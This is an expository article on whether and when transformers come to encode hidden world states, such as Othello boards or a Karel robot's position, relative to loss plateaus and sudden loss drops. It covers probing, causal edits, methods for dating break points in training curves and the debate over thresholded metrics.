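# World-state representations and the timing of loss plateaus and sudden loss drops

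## Loss curves, probes and the question of timing

A neural network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence can come to encode the world state, which is the hidden condition of the process that produced the sequence. In a board game, the world state is the board position, and a network trained on lists of moves may encode the contents of every square in its internal activity, even though its training data contain no boards. Another example of a world state is the location of a robot whose commands make up the sequence.

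Researchers have found such encodings in many trained networks. It is less clear when they form during training, and whether their formation is visible in the loss curve. Loss curves sometimes stay flat for a long stretch and then fall quickly. The encoding could form during the flat stretch, during the fall, or at a point where the curve shows no unusual change.

### Prediction, loss and checkpoints

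Most networks in this field are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or moves in a game) and gives, at every position, a probability for each token that might come next. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) writes the distribution a transformer learns as p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ).

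Training compares the network's predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, usually using cross-entropy. If the network gave that token probability p, the loss is −ln p, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of one half, and 4.09 for a probability of one in sixty. An ordinary training curve plots the aggregate loss, which is the average over all tokens.

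A model's loss can rarely reach zero. In the board game Othello, if every move in the data is drawn at random from the legal ones, even a perfect predictor can only spread its probability evenly over the legal moves. For such games, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, report a loss of 4.094 nats per move for a guess that ignores the history, 2.011 for the best possible predictor, and 2.029 for their trained transformer. A loss of 2.011 corresponds to a choice among seven or eight equally likely moves. These figures are averages, and the best possible loss varies widely between positions. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, point out that 2.0 nats might be perfect in a position with many legal moves and poor in one with only one.

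Each training step computes the loss on a batch of sequences and slightly adjusts every weight in the network in the direction that lowers it. Brodjian and colleagues ran 780,000 steps with 256 sequences in each. A plateau is a stretch of steps in which the loss barely changes but is still above its final value, and a loss drop is a short stretch in which the loss falls much faster than before and after.

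To study a network during training, researchers save copies of its weights, called checkpoints. The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can date a change. Each model in Pythia, a public family of language models, comes with 154 checkpoints. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, saved small transformers every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps and less often after that. Even closely spaced checkpoints can start too late to capture the onset of a change. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested whether Pythia models keep track of which task a prompt has assigned to which name. In one analysis of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, this information was already above its baseline at the first checkpoint, so the analysis could not show when it first emerged.

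### What a probe finds in an Othello network

Othello is the standard test case because its rules are simple and its world state is known exactly. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours on the board, which depend on the whole game so far.

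Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a string of square names from a vocabulary of 60, and nothing in the input indicated that C4 lies next to B4. The network's top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. Memorised games cannot account for the low error rate, because a second network still made only 0.02% errors when its training data excluded every game that began with one chosen opening move of the four possible, which removed a quarter of the game tree.

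They then used probes to look for the board state in the network's activations. A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train separately to predict the world state from those activations, while the network's weights stay fixed. Here, the probe uses the 512 numbers that one layer computes after a given move to predict whether each square is empty, black or white. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer. A nonlinear probe adds a small hidden layer, so it can pick up combinations that no weighted sum captures. Decodability is the probe's accuracy relative to a suitable baseline. The baseline matters because, as Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?*, a score means little until one knows how well simple inputs already predict the target.

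The error rate of linear probes on the Othello network never fell below 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% they reached on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got down to 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. The Othello network therefore seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

Linear probes had done poorly on the Othello network because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so which moves are legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. When Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead, accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. A badly chosen probe target can therefore mislead anyone trying to date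 a representation, by making it seem absent or seem to form later than it did. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later extended the Othello result to seven language models.

A second hazard is that the way a model encodes information changes during training. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fitted at one point in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. A linear transformation plus a shift, fitted on activations from both points, restored the probes to full performance, which shows that the information had survived. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports similar drift in the smallest Pythia model, where a rotation recovers much of what is lost between steps 3,000 and 143,000.

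For this reason researchers usually fit a new probe at each checkpoint. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared frozen and refitted probes while a language model underwent further training on code. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the refitted probe's fell only to 0.792, so about half of the frozen probe's drop came from the probe being out of date. Refitting can show that some simple readout exists at a checkpoint, but it does not establish whether the network's later layers have a matching readout.

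### Four possible timings

Suppose we plot decodability and loss at every checkpoint and compare their break points, the places where each curve bends most. The four possible outcomes suggest different relationships between the representation and prediction.

Decodability may rise during a plateau, before the loss drops. The natural interpretation is that the network already represents the state but lacks a later step, such as computing the legal moves from the board. A small example from Ravulapalli and Chadha shows that the loss can be high even when the state is perfectly decodable. The label Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the hidden state equals Z, and the output layer assigns logits of 0 and Z − 2 to the answers 0 and 1. A probe can read Z from the hidden state without error, but the network always answers 0, and its cross-entropy is 0.72 nats, slightly worse than the 0.69 nats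 it would get by giving each answer a probability of one half.

Billa saw a similar gap in small transformers trained on tasks from copying to multiplication. Linear probes could extract the correct answer at checkpoints where the network could not yet produce it. On addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, the effective dimension of the activations also collapsed and began to recover before accuracy rose. The networks learned the easy tasks too quickly for a gap to be visible. But Billa dated each ability to when accuracy passed 50%, and the log-probability of the correct answer, which is the loss with its sign reversed, passed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier. So the changes that came before the rise in accuracy may not have come before the drop in loss.

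If the world state becomes easier to decode during the loss drop, the simplest explanation is that a better representation of the state directly improves prediction. This result is also the easiest to over-interpret, because some other change in the network may improve both decoding and prediction, or one may improve before the other but the checkpoints may be too far apart to show the order.

A rise in probe accuracy after the loss drop would mean that the network first found a simpler way to predict moves. Trained Othello networks do contain such shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because most empty squares are legal on a crowded board. This is evidence about the order of layers and not direct evidence about training time, but it shows that a network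 can predict well without a complete board.

Late arrival is also plausible because some squares do not affect which moves are legal next. Rofin and colleagues found that probes recover these squares less well than the ones that matter, though still better than chance. They traced the learning signal for these squares to two indirect sources: later moves, whose predictions draw on earlier positions through attention, and the sharing of weights across all positions. A part of the world state that the current prediction does not depend on could therefore form late and hardly change the loss.

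Finally, the loss may decline smoothly, with no plateau or sudden drop. Decodability might rise just as gradually, which would fit a representation that improves through many small gains. It might also jump without a visible change in the loss, which is averaged over many kinds of token. In that case, only the probes can show when the representation formed.

### Decodable information and used information

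None of these timings shows that the network uses the information the probe recovers, because a probe only finds a correlation between activations and the world state. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers change the activations and check whether the predictions change accordingly.

In standard Othello, editing the model's representation of the board changes the moves it predicts. Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe classified one square as being in a different state, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer.

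Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that the board state could be linearly decoded even from one-layer Othello networks, but editing this representation did not steer the predictions. In their eight-layer network, edits failed at the last two layers, even though probe accuracy there was close to its peak.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. The decodability of nesting depth, the attention to the bracket due to be closed, and task accuracy all settled by step 5,000 of a 500,000-step run. Deleting the depth directions in harder versions of the task did not reduce accuracy, while blocking attention to the one matching bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967. The shared timing alone would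 therefore have been misleading evidence that accuracy depended on depth. However, further edits inside the attention mechanism indicated that the decoded directions do help to steer attention.

Brodjian and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, changing only the rules of Othello and keeping the architecture and training fixed. In some variants players may place a disc anywhere next to one of their own, in others discs never flip, and one variant combines both changes. The table gives decodability as the share of errors that a linear probe removes relative to a baseline that always guesses each square's most common content. The edit score runs from −1, where the model's predictions still fit the original board, to +1, where they fit the edited one.

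| Rules | Loss above the best possible (nats) | Decodability from the network | Decodability from the move list alone | Edit score through the linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.018 | 0.975 | 0.792 | +0.82 |
| Adjacent placement, discs flip | 0.005 | 0.947 | 0.888 | +0.35 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.002 | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 0.001 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 |

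All four networks predict almost perfectly, and each one's board can be decoded well. But the simpler the rules, the less the predictions respond to edits. The two middle scores vary noticeably between training runs, though the overall order is clear.

With standard placement and no flips, every game fills in the same checkerboard, so the square alone determines the colour and the network doesn't have to represent colour separately. A probe scores 1.000 even on an untrained network. A decodability curve for this game would stay at its maximum from step zero while the loss fell from 4.09 to 1.68 nats.

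With adjacent placement and no flips, legal moves still depend on colour, and the network's loss is within 0.002 nats of the best possible, so it must be using colour in some form. Yet edits through the probe fail. Brodjian and colleagues also trained a map in the opposite direction, from boards to activations. When they fitted it at a single move number, it did change the predictions, with a score of +0.86. A failed edit through a probe is therefore evidence about the directions the probe found, and does not prove that the network ignores the information.

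The same split appeared in Rayworld, their simulated world of two discs moving at constant speed, which the network receives only as a row of 128 pixels. A linear probe recovered the discs' positions and velocities well (R² of 0.87), but pushing the activations along the probe's directions did not move the discs in the predicted frame. Pushing them along directions from the reverse map, which predicts activations from positions and velocities, did move the discs, with a score of +0.59. Brodjian and colleagues suspect that the network shifts and redraws recent frames without forming a single representation of where the discs are.

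Their broader explanation is that training rewards only the smallest summary of the past that predicts as well as the full past, and this summary can be coarser than the full world state. To test this, they rendered each frame from a different viewpoint and withheld the next viewpoint until the network had fixed its internal state, so that the state had to work for every possible view. In an 8-pixel version of Rayworld, the score for edits through the linear probe rose from +0.21 to +0.55. The gain disappeared when the network had access to the whole history while drawing the frame.

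## How to date a change and compare two training curves

To say whether a representation forms before, during or after a loss drop, researchers need a date for each change. Dates read off a plot by eye depend on the reader, so Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a study of how the language model BERT acquires grammar, used a formula. For a measured quantity f and a chosen distance Δ in training steps, the break point is the step t that maximises

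[f(t+Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t−Δ)]

The first bracket is the change in f over the next Δ steps, and the second is the change over the previous Δ steps. The difference is largest where the curve bends upwards most sharply.

### A worked example

Suppose a team saves a checkpoint every 5,000 steps and gets the values below, which are invented for illustration. The "bend" columns give the formula's value with Δ = 5,000. The first and last checkpoints have no bend value because each lacks a neighbour on one side.

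| Step | Probe accuracy | Bend in accuracy | Loss (nats) | Bend in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.40 | – | 3.00 | – |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | +0.01 | 2.98 | 0.00 |
| 15,000 | 0.43 | +0.25 | 2.96 | 0.00 |
| 20,000 | 0.70 | −0.07 | 2.94 | −0.32 |
| 25,000 | 0.90 | −0.17 | 2.60 | +0.14 |
| 30,000 | 0.93 | −0.02 | 2.40 | +0.15 |
| 35,000 | 0.94 | – | 2.35 | – |

Probe accuracy breaks at 15,000 steps, where it gains 0.27 over the next interval after gaining 0.02 over the previous one.

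Because the loss falls as the network improves, its drop starts with a downward bend, and the team has to flip the sign of the loss before applying the formula. The formula then gives 20,000 steps, with a value of 0.32. Without the flip, it picks the end of the drop at 30,000 steps, where a fall of 0.20 slows to a fall of 0.05. The measured lag would then be 15,000 steps instead of 5,000.

A lag of 5,000 steps is only one checkpoint interval, so it is weak evidence of which change came first. If both changes started abruptly, accuracy began to rise between 15,000 and 20,000 steps, and the loss began to fall between 20,000 and 25,000. The true lag could then be anywhere from nearly zero to nearly 10,000 steps.

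### Checkpoint spacing, smoothing and noise

Sparse checkpoints can make separate changes look simultaneous. If the team had saved only the checkpoints at 5,000, 15,000, 25,000 and 35,000 steps, both curves would break at 15,000 and the lag would disappear. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results, in which several of BERT's skills seemed to appear together at a stage when the saved checkpoints were further apart.

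The public Pythia checkpoints are unevenly spaced. They come at initialisation, at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A change at step 300 therefore falls in a 256-step gap, and one at step 30,300 falls in a 1,000-step gap. Chen and colleagues fill in missing values from the neighbouring checkpoints, which lets them compute the formula but cannot show when within the gap the change happened.

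Smoothing can also remove a lag. Training loss is noisy, so researchers often smooth it but not the probe curve. In the example, averaging each loss with its two neighbours moves the loss break from 20,000 to 15,000 steps, because the average at 20,000 includes the low value from 25,000. Averaging each loss with the two before it leaves the break at 20,000 but delays the rest of the drop.

The result also depends on Δ. A small Δ picks up random fluctuations, while a large one merges bends that are close together and leaves more checkpoints at both ends of the curve without a value. In the example, Δ = 10,000 gives the same two break points, which is mildly reassuring, though only three checkpoints then have a value.

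The formula returns a date for every curve, even a straight line with some noise, so the size of the bend matters as well as its position. The formula adds two loss values and subtracts twice a third, so if their errors are independent, the error in the bend is √6, or about 2.4, times the error in one value. With an error of 0.02 nats in each loss value, the bend has an error of about 0.05. The bend at the start of the drop is 0.32, well above this error. The end of the drop could be at 25,000 or 30,000, because the bends there, 0.14 and 0.15, differ by less than the error.

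Other dating methods use more of the curve. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) fits two straight lines joined at a kink and takes the kink as the date. This is less sensitive to a single bad measurement, but it assumes that the curve is flat and then rises steadily. A curve that levels off again needs a third line. Another option is the halfway point between a curve's first and last values. With straight lines drawn between checkpoints, accuracy in the example is halfway up at about step 19,400 and the loss is halfway down at about step 23,900. The lag is about 4,500 steps, close to the lag from the formula. A team should use the same method for both curves.

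### Linear and logarithmic time

A run can look gradual on one time axis and abrupt on another. A score that rises at a constant rate from 0 at the start of training to 1 at step 100,000 is only at 0.1 by step 10,000. On a logarithmic axis from step 100 to step 100,000, step 10,000 is two thirds of the way across. The other 0.9 of the rise falls in the last third, so the steady rise looks like a plateau followed by a jump. Conversely, a score that gains the same amount with every doubling of training time seems to rise sharply and then stall when plotted on a linear axis.

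Logarithmic axes make early changes easier to see, but a jump that appears only on a logarithmic axis is weak evidence of an abrupt change. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, therefore looked for a jump on a linear axis. They trained a character-level transformer with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare and report an abrupt shift in the statistics of the words it generated that was not apparent in the loss.

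Changing the axis cannot reverse the order of two checkpoints, but it can change which checkpoint has the sharpest bend, although both break points stay where they are in the worked example. It also changes how large a lag looks. A lag of 5,000 steps is a third of the training so far at step 15,000 and a twentieth at step 100,000, so it helps to report lags both in steps and as a ratio.

Even on a linear step axis, unrelated changes can appear to coincide. If the optimiser moves the weights further per step for a while, every curve steepens at once. To check for this, Chen and colleagues replotted their curves against the size of the weights, their distance from the initial weights, and the approximate length of the path the weights had travelled. The abrupt changes remained on all three axes.

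### The dispute over thresholded metrics

Accuracy can make slow progress look like a jump. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument about "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly once language models pass a certain size. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets an L-token answer entirely right with probability p^L. As p rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy on ten-token answers goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%.

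"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of scoring rule. On arithmetic problems with four- or five-digit answers, the accuracy of GPT-3 models jumped with model size, but the number of edits needed to correct the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

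That argument was about model size, but the same arithmetic applies to training time and to probes. Suppose a probe classifies each square of an Othello board with 95% accuracy. If its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right on 4% of boards. At 99% per square, it gets all 64 right on 53% of boards. A plot of whole-board accuracy would show a sudden change where the per-square plot shows a small one.

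Several replies show that the choice of metric does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two exam-style benchmarks during pretraining. It began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level, whether performance was measured by accuracy, the probability given to the correct choice, or the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). The abrupt changes in BERT also remained when Chen and colleagues replaced their accuracy measures with continuous ones.

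In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the upper part of a half-billion-parameter model to 80 different random starting points and trained each copy further. The copies' accuracies fell into two clusters, and the copies in one cluster had failed to learn the answer format. Both clusters remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would fall below its cutoff, even though the last step is clearly a jump.

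A continuous metric can still exaggerate a jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracks the probability that Pythia models give to the correct next token in tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. This probability stays very small and then jumps between two neighbouring checkpoints, but it is an exponential function of the loss. If the loss on that token fell from 8 nats to 0 at one nat per checkpoint, the probability would still be under 2% halfway through and would gain 86 percentage points over the last two checkpoints.

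Their synthetic task gives firmer evidence because the loss itself drops suddenly. A small transformer reads 16 random bits and predicts 16 more. Each output bit depends on whether three particular input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each output bit stays flat and then falls abruptly, at a different time for each bit.

The safest scale for dating a change is therefore the loss. For a probe, the equivalent is its cross-entropy, plotted next to its accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a claimed jump is more convincing if it also appears when the prompt and data subset are changed.

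### Floors and ceilings for probe accuracy

Garg proposes two reference points for a probe score. The floor is the best score obtainable from a stated set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best score obtainable from everything the network received. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board, and chance is 0.46. Garg's floor is the 0.80 scored by a predictor that uses a record of which player placed each disc but ignores flips. The original linear probe for black, white and empty scored 0.74, which is below that floor, so it recovered −30% of the headroom between floor and ceiling. For "mine", "yours" and empty, the floor is 0.81 and the linear probe reaches 0.99, which is 92% of the headroom.

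The floor can change the answer to a timing question. If the worked example came from Othello, with a floor of 0.80, the accuracy of 0.70 at 20,000 steps would still be below the floor. The first evidence that the network tracks flips would appear at the 25,000-step checkpoint, when the loss had already started to fall. The break point would stay at 15,000 steps, because subtracting one constant from the accuracy and dividing by another does not move it. But it would show when the network began to keep a better record of who played where, which the network could do without tracking the board.

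An untrained network provides another baseline for readout accuracy. In *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment*, Reddy, Sabatini and Safaai (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. Early in training, while learning was stalled, a linear readout of the last hidden layer identified the digit with 88.6% accuracy. But the same kind of readout reached 89.3% before any training, so the high accuracy was not evidence that the network had learned anything.

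The ceiling matters when the input does not fully determine the world state. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several noisy studies, which required them to infer how much the studies' true effects differed. When the test data changed, a probe's R² for one key quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of headroom recovered rose from 78% to 82%, so the drop in R² was not evidence that the representation had decayed. The same misleading drop could appear in a training run if the data change partway through.

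### Loss above the entropy of the data

The loss also has a floor, which equals the entropy of the data. Training can reduce only the excess above that floor.

Plotting the full loss hides late improvements. For Othello, Brodjian and colleagues put the best possible loss at 2.011 nats. A fall from 2.05 to 2.03 halves the excess over that minimum, from 0.039 to 0.019, but is barely visible on a curve that starts above 4. If the board representation sharpens during that fall, a reader of the full-loss curve would conclude that it sharpened while the loss was flat.

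A reader who ignores the entropy can also mistake the end of learning for a plateau. In the bit-prediction task of Baherwani and colleagues, the first half of every sequence is random, so the average loss cannot go below about 0.32 nats. A network whose loss stays at this value has already learned the task.

When the entropy varies between positions or games, a common scale helps. *MetaOthello* divides the excess loss by the excess loss of a uniform guess over all 65 possible moves, then subtracts the result from 1, so a uniform guess scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1. An excess of 0.2 nats gives a score of 0.90 in a position with eight legal moves and 0.95 in a position with one, although the full losses are 2.28 and 0.20 nats. Nobody knows the entropy of ordinary text, so researchers have to compare against the loss at the end of training or the loss of a stronger model.

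### When a loss counts as being on a plateau

To identify a plateau, researchers need a numerical limit on how much the loss may change. Reddy and colleagues give a usable rule for networks trained by direct feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random connections. The loss in these networks often stalls near the value for a predictor that ignores the image and always outputs the frequency of each digit.

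Under this definition, a stall counts as a plateau if the loss, smoothed over five logged points, stays within 3% of the constant predictor's loss for at least 50 steps. Accuracy must also be no more than five percentage points above the share of the most common class. The plateau ends at the next logged step where the loss is below 90% of the constant predictor's. With ten equally common digits, the constant predictor has a loss of 3.25 nats, summed over ten yes-or-no outputs, so the smoothed loss must stay between 3.15 and 3.35 nats, and the plateau ends when the loss falls below 2.93.

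The thresholds affect the conclusion. Suppose the constant predictor's loss in the worked example is 3.00, and ignore the accuracy condition. The loss stays within 3% of that value up to 20,000 steps and first falls below 90% of it at 25,000. If the plateau ends at 25,000 steps, 93% of the total rise in probe accuracy happens during the plateau, compared with 56% if it ends at the break point, at 20,000 steps.

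The rule also finds only plateaus where the loss matches that of a constant predictor. In the bit-prediction task, the loss plateaus at several lower levels as the network learns the output bits one at a time. Finding those plateaus requires a limit on the slope of the loss and a check that the excess loss is still well above zero.

### Testing whether two changes are connected

Two curves that both improve during training will correlate even if they are unrelated. In the worked example, probe accuracy has a correlation of −0.91 with loss, but it also has a correlation of 0.94 with the step number, which contains no information about the board. Comparing the changes from one checkpoint to the next removes most of the shared trend. The correlation between the gain in accuracy and the fall in loss is then only 0.29, because the largest gain in accuracy comes one interval before the largest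 fall in loss.

A better test is to repeat the run with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and often the order of the data. Baherwani and colleagues used ten seeds for each size of Pythia model and found that the same skill could appear at very different steps, or never. This variation is useful because, if a representation drives a loss drop, runs in which it forms late should also have late drops. If either change were equally likely to come first, the representation would come first in all ten runs with a probability of about one in a thousand, and in all three of three runs with a probability of one in eight. Repeating the run does not correct a biased method, however, since smoothing only one of the curves would shift the lag in the same direction every time.

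The lag has to be measured in each run before any averaging. Suppose ten runs each jump from 0 to 1, the first at step 10,000, the second at step 20,000, and so on up to step 100,000. Their average rises by only 0.1 every 10,000 steps, so it doesn't show the jump from 0 to 1. If another quantity jumps 5,000 steps later in every run, its average looks almost the same, and the lag is hard to see. Zhao and colleagues found a related effect across model sizes, where the average score rose fairly smoothly while the most common score jumped.

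Comparing finished models can miss a relationship that shows up in the timing of changes during training. Across 25 finished BERT models, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between attention to grammar and either loss or grammatical ability, although changes in all three follow one another closely within a run.

Changing a training setting shows whether two break points move together. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* reports that the date at which transformers learn to unscramble sentences in an artificial language grows as the number of properties in the language to the power 1.4, so doubling the number of properties multiplies the date by about 2.6. If the skill depends on a representation, the representation should not arrive later than the skill at any setting. If the representation's arrival is also what holds the skill back, its date should shift by a similar factor.

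Some settings are poor tests because they speed up or slow down everything in the run. When Reddy and colleagues changed all their learning rates together, the end of the plateau moved in inverse proportion, as any other event in the run probably would. Changing one rate at a time was more informative. According to their fitted formula, doubling only the output layer's rate shortens the plateau by about 34%, and doubling only the hidden layers' rate shortens it by about 24%, so the plateau's length depends on both parts of the network.

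Interventions are the strongest test because they directly change one of the two things being compared. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from the first Pythia checkpoint that could do a task and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. Replacing the patterns of 16 attention heads, the units that move information between positions, recovered most of the missing performance. So the rest of the earlier network was already nearly good enough, and attention was the bottleneck. In the bit-prediction task, they nudged attention towards the correct input bits throughout training, and the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately.

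Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised attention between grammatically linked words. They acknowledge that such a term may also affect something closely related to its target. One could run a similar experiment on world states by rewarding or penalising how well the board can be decoded during training, then checking whether the loss drop moves earlier or later.

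## Decodability and loss in models of programs, mazes, games and hidden Markov processes

Few researchers have measured decodability and loss in the same training run, and even fewer have compared the two curves. The most complete measurements come from a language model trained on programs for a simulated robot, where one part of the loss has both a plateau and a drop. Studies of mazes, chess and hidden Markov processes also track a representation through training, but usually compare it with something other than the loss.

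### A language model of robot programs

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a 350-million-parameter transformer to write programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around an 8×8 grid. Its five instructions move the robot forward, turn it left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. The programs have no loops or conditions, so each instruction produces exactly one new state of the grid.

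Each training example has five random starting grids, the five grids that a program turns them into, and then the program. The 500,000 programs have 6 to 10 instructions each. The text never shows the grids in between, so the robot's position partway through a program is a hidden world state. After about 76,000 steps, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of 10,000 new sets of grids. A program counts as correct if it turns all five starting grids into the right final grids.

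Jin and Rinard report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so when perplexity is flat, the loss is too. For example, a guess among five equally likely instructions has a perplexity of 5 and a loss of 1.61 nats. The "reference programs" in the table are the programs that generated the test grids.

| Part of training | Approximate steps | Perplexity on reference programs | Programs the network writes | Correct programs | Decodability |
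|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0–38,000 | Flat from about step 15,000 | Very repetitive | About 10% | Noisy |
| Third quarter | 38,000–57,000 | Falls | More and more varied | 10% to 25% | Reaches its minimum |
| Last quarter | 57,000–76,000 | Falls at about the same rate | About as varied as before | 25% to over 90% | Rises steadily |

This plateau is visible only because Jin and Rinard plotted the program tokens separately. Perplexity over all tokens improved throughout the run. Each example has ten grids of 64 tokens and a program of about eight, so program tokens make up little more than 1% of the text, and a drop of half a nat on them would lower the aggregate loss by about 0.006 nats.

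Every 4,000 steps, or about 5% of the run, they had the network write programs and recorded its activations, averaged over layers. They then trained new probes to predict the direction the robot faces, its position relative to its starting square, and whether an obstacle is in front of it. The decodability score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies. The table shows the scores at the end of training. R² measures how well a straight line fits the relationship between decodability and the share of correct programs in the second half of training.

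| Probe | True meanings | Left and right swapped | All instructions reassigned | R² with correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% | 0.904 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% | 0.886 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% | 0.821 |

The R² values are high but are weak evidence of a direct link. With one measurement every 4,000 steps, they rest on only nine or ten points, and both quantities rise over the measured period. They also relate decodability to correct programs, not to the loss.

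### Why the early probe scores are unreliable

Jin and Rinard probed the network while it wrote its own programs, so the probe's task changed with the network's output. About 20% of the way through training, the network produced the same program for every set of grids: nine instructions to pick up a marker. Because picking up markers does not move the robot, its position relative to the start was always zero, and a probe could score 100% on position without reading anything from the activations. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports similar repetition in other transformers during plateaus.

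The fall in decodability in the third quarter is misleading for the same reason. As the programs became more varied, the robot ended up in more places and the probe's task became harder, so the score could fall even while the network's representation was improving.

The two columns with changed meanings come from a control for what the probe can work out by itself. The activations might hold only the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might learn to trace the robot's path from that list. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and activations but changed what the instructions do. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In another, every instruction gets a new meaning, so "turn right" moves the robot forward, for example. They computed the robot's new paths and trained new probes to predict them. If the activations held only a list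 of instructions, the new probes should do about as well as the originals.

All the new probes did worse, by about 2 to 6 percentage points with left and right swapped and 6 to 12 points with every instruction reassigned. The larger gap is harder to interpret because the reassignment also changes the difficulty of the task. Two of the five original instructions turn the robot, but four of the five reassigned ones do, so its direction changes more often. Swapping left and right is the fairer comparison because it leaves the number of turns unchanged. It is also a demanding test, since a probe that can read the robot's true path can often get the swapped path by reflecting it.

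Memorization of the training text cannot explain the scores either. Every training program has at least six instructions, so the text never includes the result of running only one to five. The strongest probe still recovered the robot's position 93.3% of the time after one instruction and 74.9% after five. Accuracy continued to fall with longer programs, as expected if errors accumulate with each instruction.

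### When the robot's state became decodable

The gap in score between the true and swapped meanings is a better guide to timing than the raw score. It stayed near zero through the first half of training and into the start of the third quarter. It became clearly positive around the last quarter, for both short and long programs. The loss on program tokens started to fall at about step 38,000, and decodability began to rise steadily at about step 57,000. This difference of almost five checkpoint intervals is too large to be explained by sparse checkpoints.

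By these dates, the state became decodable after the loss drop had begun but before it had finished. Of the four possible timings, this is closest to a late arrival, in which the network first finds a simpler way to improve its predictions. The network may first have learned which sequences of instructions are plausible, and only later what each instruction does to the grid. Jin and Rinard give a similar account, calling the third quarter of training "syntax acquisition" and the last quarter "semantics acquisition". The learning rate fell linearly after the first 3,000 steps, so a sudden change in the training schedule cannot explain either date.

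However, the control cannot rule out an earlier start during the plateau. Swapping left and right does not affect a program that only picks up markers, so the true and swapped paths are identical and the gap is zero whatever the network represents. A better test would use the same varied programs at every checkpoint. Jin and Rinard fed the network the reference programs in one version, but they plotted the results only as a difference from the scores on the network's own programs.

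The model also improves less abruptly than the sharp rise in correct programs suggests, as with other all-or-nothing scores. If any one error makes an eight-instruction program incorrect and errors are independent, success rates of 10%, 25% and 92.4% correspond to accuracies of 75%, 84% and 99% per instruction. Accuracy per instruction then rises 9 points in the third quarter and 15 in the last, a much more even improvement than the rise in correct programs.

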